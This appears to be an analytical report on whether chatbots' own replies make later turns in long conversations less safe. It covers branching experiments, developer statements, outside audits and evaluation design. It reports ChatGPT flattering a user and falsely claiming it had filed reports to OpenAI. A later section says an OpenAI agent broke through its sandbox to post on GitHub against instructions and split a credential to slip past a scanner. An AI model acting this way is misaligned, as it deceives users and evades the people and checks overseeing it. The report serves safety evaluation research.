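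The other experiment kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's reply at the turning point with a safer one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The conversation then continued from both the original reply and the replacement. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the replacement, with a T value of −9.33.

A T value measures how clearly an average difference stands out from the noise. If $\bar d$ is the average difference within the $n$ pairs of branches and $s$ is the spread of those differences, then

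$$T=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}} .$$

Values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to arise by chance, so both effects are real. But $T$ doesn't measure their size. With 482 pairs, an average drop of one point with a spread of 2.35 gives −9.33, and so does a drop of half a point with a spread of 1.18. So the two values don't show that the user's message matters four times as much as the chatbot's. The tests also weren't equally hard, because the calmer user message came immediately before the reply the team scored, whereas the simulated user got another turn to push the chatbot after its safer reply.

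For the chatbot's reply, the peer review file gives the differences in points on the ten-point scale:

| Turns after the changed reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in concern | −0.68 | −0.74 | −0.66 | −0.63 | −0.42 |

The average difference of about −0.63 is compatible with the paper's summary of the effect as β = −0.41. A straight line through the five differences starts at −0.82 just before the first turn and shrinks by 0.063 per turn. The published coefficients, −0.41 for the difference and 0.031 for the fading, are almost exactly half of these values, as expected when statistical software codes the two branches as −1 and +1. Reading β as the difference in points would therefore underestimate the effect.

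The fading was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). If the true difference stayed constant, fading at least this strong would still appear by chance in more than a quarter of such experiments. That doesn't show that the difference lasts, because the fitted straight line would reach zero after about 13 turns, and five turns of data are too few to distinguish that from a permanent change. One safer reply lowered the score by well under one point on a ten-point scale. This improved the conversations but didn't make them safe, at least when the user had instructions to keep pushing.

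Scoring errors may have lowered the average effect. Some of the replies that scored 7 were probably not very harmful, and replacing those would change little. Replacing a reply that really was harmful could therefore have a larger effect than the average.

### The direct effect of a reply and its effect through the user

The safer reply could have worked because the chatbot reads it when writing the next answer, or because it changes what the user writes in between. Weilnhammer and colleagues generated a new user message in each branch, so their result combines the two effects. In an exploratory analysis, the simulated users seemed more challenged after the safer reply and were very slightly less forceful. The team considers this hard to interpret because the simulated user's job was to keep pressing.

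The combined effect is the right one to measure if the goal is to learn whether replacing a bad reply would help in practice. To test whether a model's own words mislead it, the experimenter would have to send the same user message in both branches, as in the running-sum task. Some messages would then sound odd ("Exactly, so I should quit!" in response to a warning), but a neutral one such as "What should I do next?" would fit either branch.

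The chatbots gave much safer answers to the calmer user message even though all of their earlier replies were still in the context, which suggests that they can recover. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message largely determines a model's position on the Assistant Axis. However, the turning point is by definition the *first* reply to score 7, so the chatbot had not yet said anything that bad. The experiment therefore shows that a calmer message can prevent a concerning reply, but it doesn't test whether one would still make the chatbot's answers safer ten turns after such a reply.

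### Was the turning-point reply unlucky?

Nothing so far shows that the replies at the turning points were rare. The replacement was a rewrite by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least concerning of the nine chatbots, and not a second sample from the chatbot under test. To see why this matters, let $V(h)$ be the chance that a conversation ends badly from history $h$ onwards, averaged over all the replies the chatbot might give next, and let $V(h,r)$ be the chance once it has given reply $r$. How unlucky the reply was is the difference

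$$V(h,r)-V(h).$$

The rewriting experiment compares the outcomes of the original reply with those of a reply that the chatbot might never have written. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of conversations end badly after the original reply, 80% on average over the chatbot's own possible replies, and 60% after the rewrite. The experiment would find an effect of 25 percentage points, but bad luck in sampling would account for only five of them. The other 20 would come from the difference between this chatbot's usual behaviour and a better one's.

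Most of the turning points in SIM-VAIL were probably of this ordinary kind. Of the eight chatbots' 720 conversations, 518 (72%) qualified for branching. If a conversation needed a one-in-500 reply to go wrong, only about 2% of ten-turn conversations would contain one. Most conversations with these users included a concerning reply, though such replies may be rare in everyday chats.

The three repeats of each test also indicate how much of the variation in conversation scores was due to chance. The intraclass correlation between repeats was 0.75, so about three quarters of that variation came from the choice of profile and chatbot, and about a quarter came from differences between repeats of the same combination. That quarter also includes chance in the simulated user's messages and some noise from the scorer, so the chatbot's own sampling accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

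The share of variation due to chance depends on which profiles and chatbots are compared. SIM-VAIL includes both very safe and very unsafe chatbots, so the differences between combinations of profile and chatbot are large and chance looks less important. For one person using one chatbot, the profile and model are fixed, so all the remaining variation is due to chance. Three repeats are also too few to reveal rare disasters. If one run in 100 went terribly wrong, the chance of seeing one in three runs would be about 3%.

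A direct test would be to return to each turning point and have the same chatbot answer a hundred times. If 90 of the answers scored 7 or more, the original reply was typical, and the cause lies earlier in the conversation or in the model itself. If only one did, the original reply was rare. Repeating this at every turn would show where the risk jumped. That may be before the first score of 7, since a milder reply two turns earlier may have raised the risk more.

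### A million-word conversation with ChatGPT

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that ten turns is very short compared with the conversations that have done people serious harm, which often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, had one of the few long conversations that an outsider has analysed in full. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he stopped believing this after about three weeks with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

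Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the whole record with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to build a tractor beam and to warn the US National Security Agency about flaws in the internet's security. Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this kind of behaviour. Futurism reported that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique.

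Stanford researchers who study such chat logs advise caution about percentages from automatic labelling, and these would be more informative alongside the same figures for ordinary conversations. Still, agreement was clearly the norm in this conversation. The percentages don't show how it became the norm, because they would look much the same whether ChatGPT had flattered Brooks from the first day or one unlucky early reply had set off the flattery. Plotting the labels against turn number would help distinguish these possibilities.

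The order of events in a transcript can rule out some explanations. If a user claims a great discovery before the chatbot has praised anything, then the chatbot's praise didn't prompt the claim. But a transcript contains only one reply to each message, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT would usually have said at that point, or what Brooks would have written after a less enthusiastic reply. Brooks's transcript is also famous because of how the conversation ended. Other people may have received equally extravagant replies and stopped chatting, and newspapers don't report on their transcripts.

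The end of the conversation illustrates the difficulty. When Brooks realised he had been misled, he told ChatGPT to report the matter to OpenAI. It answered that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he doubted this, it insisted, and a few hours later it said it had submitted several critical flags. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no way to send such a report. This looks like a model building on its own earlier false claim, but it could equally be a model that gives this false answer to anyone who asks. Adler mentions another user in distress who believed his messages were reaching OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT, which suggests that the false claim didn't depend on anything peculiar to Brooks's conversation. Sending the same request many times in fresh chats, with and without the first false promise in the context, would distinguish the two explanations.

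Gemini's role in the recovery is ambiguous for a similar reason. It was a different model and had presumably read little or none of the million words, and either difference could explain why it gave Brooks a more sober answer. If he had asked ChatGPT the same question in a new conversation, the comparison would have been better evidence of the history's effect.

Even with a complete record, it is hard to tell what was happening to the person. Morrin and colleagues, most of them clinicians, warn that two people in very different mental states can write similar messages. A reader of the transcript can much more reliably find the turn at which ChatGPT's replies changed than the moment Brooks began to believe them. Adler suspects a combination of causes, including the model's tendencies, the product's design, the way some people talk to it and the company's lack of support.

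Resampling ChatGPT's replies in the real conversation would show how unusual they were, but it would require the same version of the model, the hidden system prompt, and any memories ChatGPT had saved about Brooks. By October 2025, OpenAI was describing the version he had used as an earlier one.

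## Reading what developers say about safeguards in long conversations

Only OpenAI has what a tester would need to resample Brooks's conversation. Developers also hold huge numbers of long conversations that outsiders never see, so their public statements are worth reading closely, even though they contain few numbers. Microsoft and OpenAI have acknowledged that their chatbots became less reliable in long conversations, and Anthropic's models have scored lower in conversations than on single messages. None of these statements separates the effect of the model's own replies from the effect of the user's messages or the conversation's length, although one of Anthropic's tests comes close.

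### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. After the first week of testing, it acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suggested two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft didn't list the model's own replies as a cause, although a model that copies its earlier replies would also become repetitive. It presented both causes as beliefs and described no experiment.

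In a follow-up, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start again with an empty context. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns per session and let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

Clearing the context removes the user's earlier messages and the model's earlier replies, and it also shortens the text. It should help whether the problem comes from the messages, the replies or the length, so an improvement wouldn't show which one was the cause.

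According to Microsoft, only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Even if every one of them had gone badly, the failure rate over all chats would have risen by no more than about one percentage point, so a serious problem in long conversations can be hard to see in an overall average.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, and that some of what the model learned in safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number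 when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later write something its safeguards should have prevented.

The admission is credible partly because it was awkward for OpenAI, which was facing a wrongful-death suit. But it also implies that the safeguards mostly work in ordinary use, which benefits the company.

A model's weights stay fixed during a chat, so its training can't literally degrade, but the trained behaviour can show up less strongly in its replies as the context grows. OpenAI didn't explain what in the context weakens it, and gave no figures for conversations of different lengths. The hotline example could also occur without any weakening. If every reply had the same 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, a conversation with 500 replies would have a 39% chance of containing at least one that did. To demonstrate a decline, OpenAI would have to publish the failure rate per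 reply at different turns.

OpenAI also listed a separate problem with its classifiers, the programs that check replies and block those that violate the rules, which sometimes rated content as less serious than it was. Retraining the chatbot wouldn't fix this, because the classifiers are separate from it.

According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025), the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in Raine's conversations, six times as often as he did. If the count is right, most mentions of suicide in the context came from the model. This doesn't show that these replies made later ones worse. A chatbot usually writes much more than the user does, and the count may include replies that urged him to get help.

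A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon pass some conversations to a reasoning model when its system detected acute distress. OpenAI had found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The conversation history stays the same after the switch, so the reasoning model has to continue from another model's replies. Reasoning models had mixed results in the experiments with planted errors, so it's hard to predict how well they would recover here.

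### The first figures for long conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a set of difficult long conversations. It based these conversations on real situations and selected them because a model was likely to fail. In the caption to a chart of conversations where users ask for self-harm instructions, OpenAI also writes that the newest version's safety "holds up better over long conversations". This implies that the older version's safety declined more as conversations went on, and it is the closest OpenAI comes to publishing a measured decline.

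OpenAI doesn't say whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being safe, only about 8% of 50-turn conversations would have no unsafe replies. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary use, because it chose hard cases.

Even a much lower failure rate would affect many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* in February 2026. If the share was still the same, about 1.35 million people had such conversations each week, and a 1% failure rate would affect about 13,500 of them.

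The score tables in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) don't break results down by conversation length, but they help show whether the failures were rare replies. OpenAI built one of its new tests around mental-health cases that its existing models handled poorly. Choosing cases this way can select prompts that a model failed only by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts, and a tester keeps the 100 or so that it failed. On a second try, the same model would pass about 90 of them.

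OpenAI later ran the August version of GPT-5 on the finished test, and it passed only 27% of the time. Bad replies were therefore usual for these inputs, though the inputs themselves were rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The October version passed 93% of the time, so training could fix most of these failures. The test wasn't limited to long conversations, and failures that appear only after 100 turns may be different.

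### Anthropic's test of recovery

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from three tests about suicide and self-harm. In the first, the model answered a single message that showed a clear risk. In the second, it had a conversation of several turns. In the third, it continued a real conversation that a user had shared through the feedback button. An older Claude model had written the earlier replies in that conversation. The table shows how often three of Anthropic's models responded appropriately.

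| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The two Opus models are 1.4 percentage points apart on single messages and 30 points apart over several turns, so testing only single messages would have made them look almost equally safe. The drop from the first row to the second is harder to interpret because the conversations used different scenarios and gave the models more ways to lose marks. Anthropic also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing.

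Anthropic considers the third test harder because Claude treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. It compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. Here Anthropic does identify the model's own replies, or replies the model treats as its own, as a cause of trouble.

But the test doesn't isolate that cause, because the old conversations contain a distressed user's messages as well as the poor replies, and either could make a good answer harder. Opus 4.5 even scored higher on this test than on the second one, so the choice of scenarios matters a lot. Rerunning the same conversations with each old reply replaced by a good one of equal length would separate the two effects. If Sonnet 4.5 then scored 90% instead of 73%, the old replies would account for 17 percentage points.

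The test also can't show whether rare replies matter more than common ones. A reply that an older Claude model gave routinely might be very unusual for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic doesn't report how likely the new models were to write the replies they had to continue from.

A similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had much worse results. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes so much that users could find it excessive.

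The recovery rate was one of the most important unknowns in the calculation for 50-turn conversations. These results suggest that a model's recovery rate varies with what went wrong. Opus 4.5 usually did well when it took over a conversation about self-harm that had gone wrong, but it rarely corrected flattery. The invented physicist's conversation would be much more like the flattery case.

### Carrying warning signs forward

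*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, describes an update for conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take more account of earlier warning signs. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations containing signs of serious risk. If a note is relevant to a later chat, ChatGPT can use it to recognise that an apparently harmless request may not be harmless. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

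OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations. It reported only the improvements, without the starting rates, and "improved by 50%" could mean either half as many safe responses again or 50 percentage points more. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each figure still sets a limit on the starting rate:

| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate if the improvement is relative | Highest possible starting rate if it is in percentage points |
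|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't name the model behind the other two.

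So before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations. This result isn't directly comparable with the "over 95% reliability" of the previous October, because the tests were different. The October chart covered requests for self-harm instructions, which a model can recognise without any context. The May tests included requests whose meaning depended on something the user had written much earlier.

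These failures are in a sense the reverse of self-conditioning, because old text had too little influence on the next answer. Deleting old text could reduce self-conditioning but make these failures worse.

The gains within one long conversation presumably come from the new training, because the summaries are meant to carry information between conversations. OpenAI doesn't report the effect of each change separately.

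Safety summaries also create a new way for a model's output to become input. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistake in a summary could reach a new conversation without the messages that contradict it, which would still be there in a transcript. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without summaries, but this comparison doesn't test what happens when a summary is wrong.

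### An agent that works for days

OpenAI's July 2026 statement, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, is about an agent, not a chatbot. OpenAI had built a model that could work on a task by itself for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI suspended access to it.

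In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked an action because it detected an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner.

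In a chat, replies can get worse because the user keeps pushing. That explanation is much less likely here, because an agent's context consists mostly of its own output and the results of its actions. But the amount of the agent's own output grows with the length of the context, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects.

Some of these failures may not involve any decline. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being something it shouldn't do, it has a 63% chance of doing such a thing at least once, even if it is as careful at the end as at the start. OpenAI mostly emphasizes persistence. Earlier models gave up when the sandbox stopped them, but this one kept trying.

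The one real decline OpenAI found was in how well its models remembered instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. The results of an agent's commands may weaken its instructions, just as Li and colleagues thought users' messages weakened LLaMA2's system prompt.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

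A footnote adds that a replay doesn't always lead to the same bad action, partly because of randomness. One replay without the bad action therefore doesn't show that a repair worked. If the bad action occurs in one run out of ten, a single replay will look fine 90% of the time even without a repair.

### Tests by outsiders

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, tests chatbots with accounts that pose as teenagers. In October 2025 it concluded that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations". A month later, after tests with psychiatrists at Stanford, it reported the same pattern for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). The chatbots often handled short exchanges well, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones.

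The short tests, however, used explicit statements, while in the long ones the symptoms emerged gradually and indirectly. A hint is harder to recognise than a plain statement, even in a first message. Sending the same hints all at once would have helped to separate the effect of length from the effect of indirectness.

Common Sense Media also suggested that chatbots process messages somewhat independently. That isn't literally true, but a model can fail to connect warning signs even when all of them are in its context. OpenAI's May update was meant to address this problem.

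Such failures aren't inevitable. In March, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

The organisation's latest tests, in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged necessary. One experiment varied conversation length, but it measured alerts to parents, not the quality of replies. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of these new accounts triggered an alert. The study's only four alerts came from accounts that testers had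 used for such conversations for weeks.

This safeguard seems to become more active as the history grows, unlike the trained behaviour that OpenAI described in August 2025. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI told the testers that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links the accounts, and some of the new accounts were newer than that. Others were older and still produced no alerts. OpenAI disputes the wider findings and says the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The institute that ran the tests discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates.

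Another audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), gives a reason for caution about automated tests, including the developers' own. It compared chatbots in their normal chat windows with the same companies' models running through the API, the programming interface that automated tests use, and found that they behaved very differently. It also found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour, such as flattery, differed greatly in how that behaviour developed from turn to turn. A single score per conversation, like most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, can't show these turn-to-turn changes.

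### What the lawsuits allege

By February 2026, a court had combined mental-health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding in California. Eight American states sued the company that October. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, and Oregon followed in November (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). OpenAI told the eight states that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

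Makers of companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, face similar claims. Global News reported that a Florida mother alleges a Character.AI chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship that led to his suicide.

If the eight states are right that the agreeableness was designed, harmful replies to vulnerable users would be fairly ordinary behaviour for ChatGPT. But OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models might not behave as intended in "some rare cases". As with Brooks's conversation, OpenAI would have to resample ChatGPT's replies at the same points to find out whether such replies are ordinary or rare.

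## Designing tests that include the model's own replies

To find these failures before users do, a developer needs a test in which the model's own replies can affect what happens next. A single-turn test sends one message and scores one reply, so that reply can't affect later ones. In the suicide and self-harm tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, for example, the single messages came "without any prior conversation or context". Anthropic also left out Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies.

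A test that samples only first replies estimates the failure rate in a fresh context, and more samples only make that estimate more precise. In the earlier two-state model, the chatbot gives an odd reply with probability 0.002 per turn, so about 60 of 30,000 first replies will be odd. But the test ends each conversation before the chatbot has to answer another message with the odd reply in its context.

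### Fixed histories and live rollouts

To get beyond the first turn, testers can use a fixed history, in which they write or copy the earlier part of the conversation and ask the model only for the next reply. Or they can run a live rollout, in which the model writes every reply and a simulated user, usually another language model, responds.

| Design | Author of the earlier replies | What the test measures |
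|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Nobody | Failure rate in a fresh context |
| Fixed history | The tester or another model | Failure rate after a history that the tester chose |
| Live rollout | The model under test | Failure rate over whole conversations with this simulated user |

In a test with a fixed history, even one 20 turns long, the model under test wrote none of the earlier replies. The tester scores its one new reply without feeding it back to the model, just as in a single-turn test. The replies in the history can still cause a failure, but if they are all sensible, the model never has to continue from an odd one. If the tester plants an odd reply, the test measures the risk after that reply but not how often the model would have written it. A 10% failure rate after a planted "historic discovery" could mean one extra failure in 100 conversations or one in 100,000, depending on how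 often the model writes such a reply itself.

In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li and colleagues call a test static if the model's reply doesn't affect later messages, and interactive if it does. They class MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, as largely static because the second question is the same however the model answers the first.

As a compromise, the tester can script the user's messages but leave the model's own replies in the context. A reply can then affect later replies directly, but not by changing what the user says. Runs are easy to compare because any difference between them must come from the model. However, some scripted messages won't fit the replies they follow, which also happens when two branches receive identical messages.

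### How many conversations a test needs

If a failure has probability $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

This is the rule of three, which also works in reverse. After $n$ samples without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The rule gives the following results for the two-state model without recovery.

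| Turns per conversation | Conversations that fail | Conversations needed | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 0.23% | 1,300 | 6,500 |
| 10 | 0.79% | 380 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 8.1% | 37 | 1,850 |
| 100 | 17.3% | 18 | 1,800 |

(The rule slightly overstates the number when failures are common. The exact figure for 50 turns is 36.)

Testing with 50-turn conversations takes a sixteenth as many turns as testing with single prompts. This saving comes entirely from the drifted state. Without it, only 0.5% of 50-turn conversations would fail, and the tester would need 600 of them, or 30,000 turns, the same as with single prompts. Lengthening the conversations from 50 turns to 100 saves almost no further turns, because by then the risk of failure grows nearly in proportion to length.

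Counting turns understates the computation that long conversations need, because the model rereads the whole context every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes $1+2+\dots+50=1{,}275$ turns' worth of text in one 50-turn conversation and about 47,000 in 37 of them, which is more than it processes for the 30,000 single prompts. Software can avoid most of this rereading by storing the results for text already processed, but the tester still has to pay for the simulated user and the grader.

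A single observed failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If exactly one of 37 conversations fails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 14%. Measuring a rate of 8.1% to within two percentage points would take about 700 conversations.

### Branching from an odd reply

Most turns in a live rollout are uneventful. If the tester mainly wants to know how much risk comes from odd replies, it is more efficient to measure how often they arise, separately measure how often conversations fail after one, and multiply the two rates.

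For the invented physicist, the tester could draw 5,000 replies to the first message, of which about ten would be odd, and continue the conversation from each of the ten 20 times, for ten more turns each. With a 10% risk per turn and no recovery, about 65% of the continuations would fail. The estimated probability of getting an odd first reply and then failing within ten turns is

$$0.002\times 0.65=0.0013 .$$

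This takes 5,000 first replies and at most 2,000 later turns. To see ten such failures by running whole conversations, the tester would need about 7,700 conversations of 11 turns, or 85,000 turns. The two estimates would be about equally precise, each with a standard error of roughly a third of its value. Almost all the uncertainty in the branching estimate comes from having found only ten odd replies, so continuing the same ten more often would barely reduce it.

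An automatic grader used to find the ten would also flag about 50 ordinary replies if it wrongly flags 1% of them, so a person should read whatever it flags. The product covers only odd *first* replies. The tester would have to repeat the procedure at later turns, where odd replies may be more or less common, and add the failures that happen without any odd reply.

It matters who writes the odd reply. Let $K$ be the set of odd replies and $V(h,r)$ the chance that the conversation ends badly after history $h$ and reply $r$. The failure rate to multiply by is an average over the odd replies that the model itself gives, weighted by how often it gives them:

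$$f_1=\sum_{r\in K}P(r\mid h,\ r\in K)\,V(h,r).$$

Suppose that 90% of the model's odd replies are mild, such as "This may be a real breakthrough", and that 20% of conversations fail after a mild reply. The other 10% are the full historic-discovery announcement, after which 80% of conversations fail. Then $f_1=0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8=0.26$. A tester who writes the announcement by hand and plants it in every conversation would get 80%, about three times $f_1$. Planted replies can also make the estimate too low, because the model may more easily reject a reply in an unfamiliar style as not its own.

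Choosing replies by what happened afterwards causes a similar bias. If the tester looks through failed conversations for the reply that seems to have caused the failure, the failure rate after such replies will look high even if they had no effect. The tester has to select odd replies by their content, before continuing the conversation.

### DIVERT

DIVERT already uses branching to test customer-service agents more efficiently. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, tested the method on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. In these tasks, the agent can look things up and make changes but must follow company policy, and a program checks whether the agent did the task correctly.

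DIVERT starts with some complete conversations and saves a snapshot before each user message, including the history, the state of the company's database and everything else needed to resume. A language model then reads a finished conversation and picks the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. It writes three alternatives that keep the user's goal, and the software chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original. The conversation resumes from the snapshot with the new message. In one example, the original customer had no proof of travel insurance, and the agent rightly didn't cancel the reservation. In the new version, the customer gave a made-up confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the reservation even though the company's records showed no insurance.

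Running two complete conversations and four branches per airline task used 1.0 million tokens and revealed at least one failure in each of 43 tasks. Running six complete conversations per task used 1.1 million tokens and revealed failures in 40 tasks.

Nakash and colleagues also report failed conversations per 100,000 tokens, but this measure favours branching because a fatal mistake made before the branching point counts as another failure in every branch, for few extra tokens. Counting the different tasks with a failure avoids this problem. By that count, branching found failures in slightly fewer tasks than complete conversations did when the simulated user carried on as usual from the chosen point (75 compared with 78, averaged over the three domains). The count rose to 81 only with the new user messages. So the extra failures came from the unusual user messages, while reusing the openings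 saved tokens.

DIVERT changes what the user writes but never deliberately changes what the agent writes, so it doesn't measure the effect of an odd reply. It could if the software saved the snapshot one step earlier, just before the agent's reply, and sampled that reply many times. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary use, a tester would also have to skip the step that picks the most unusual message, because failures after deliberately unusual messages can't be averaged into that rate.

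### Rerunning the same scenario

Live rollouts vary so much by chance that one transcript is a poor guide to how a model behaves. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for coldness towards someone who shares a painful experience. A simulated user follows a plan of growing pressure and adapts it to the model's replies. Each conversation has five user messages and five replies, which are ten turns in the paper's terms and five in this report's.

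The models failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. For each failure, the automatic grader quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly, and only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply. A single-turn test would have missed nearly all of these failures. But as in SIM-VAIL, the user's growing pressure could explain the late failures just as well as the models' own replies. The clearest sign of a failure also isn't always the first one in the conversation.

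Pulipaka and colleagues then ran 200 of the scenarios three times with each of three models. Two runs of the same sycophancy scenario with the same model got different verdicts 29% of the time, compared with 23% for coldness. Yet each model's overall sycophancy rate changed by only three to five percentage points between repeats, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

These results fit together. If scenario $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, two runs disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Write $d$ for the average disagreement over $n$ scenarios. The standard deviation of the overall failure rate from one repeat to the next is then

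$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} ,$$

which is 3.8 percentage points for $d=0.29$ and $n=100$, and 1.9 points for all 390 scenarios. The changes in individual verdicts mostly cancel out.

Chance differences between runs don't cancel out for someone investigating a single alarming conversation. The three models failed a little over half of the sycophancy scenarios on average, and two runs of the same scenario disagreed 29% of the time. They would disagree about 48% of the time if the choice of scenario made no difference, and never if it decided everything, so about 60% of the variation in single verdicts is chance. That is a larger share than in SIM-VAIL, where the profiles and chatbots differed much more.

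Both sides of the conversation introduce randomness. A model compared transcripts of the reruns in pairs and judged only 2% of pairs to be essentially the same conversation. It typically placed the first divergence at the second or third of the ten messages. It attributed the divergence to the simulated user in 69% of pairs, to the model under test in 21% and to both in 10%. So in most pairs, the divergence didn't begin with an unusual reply from the model under test.

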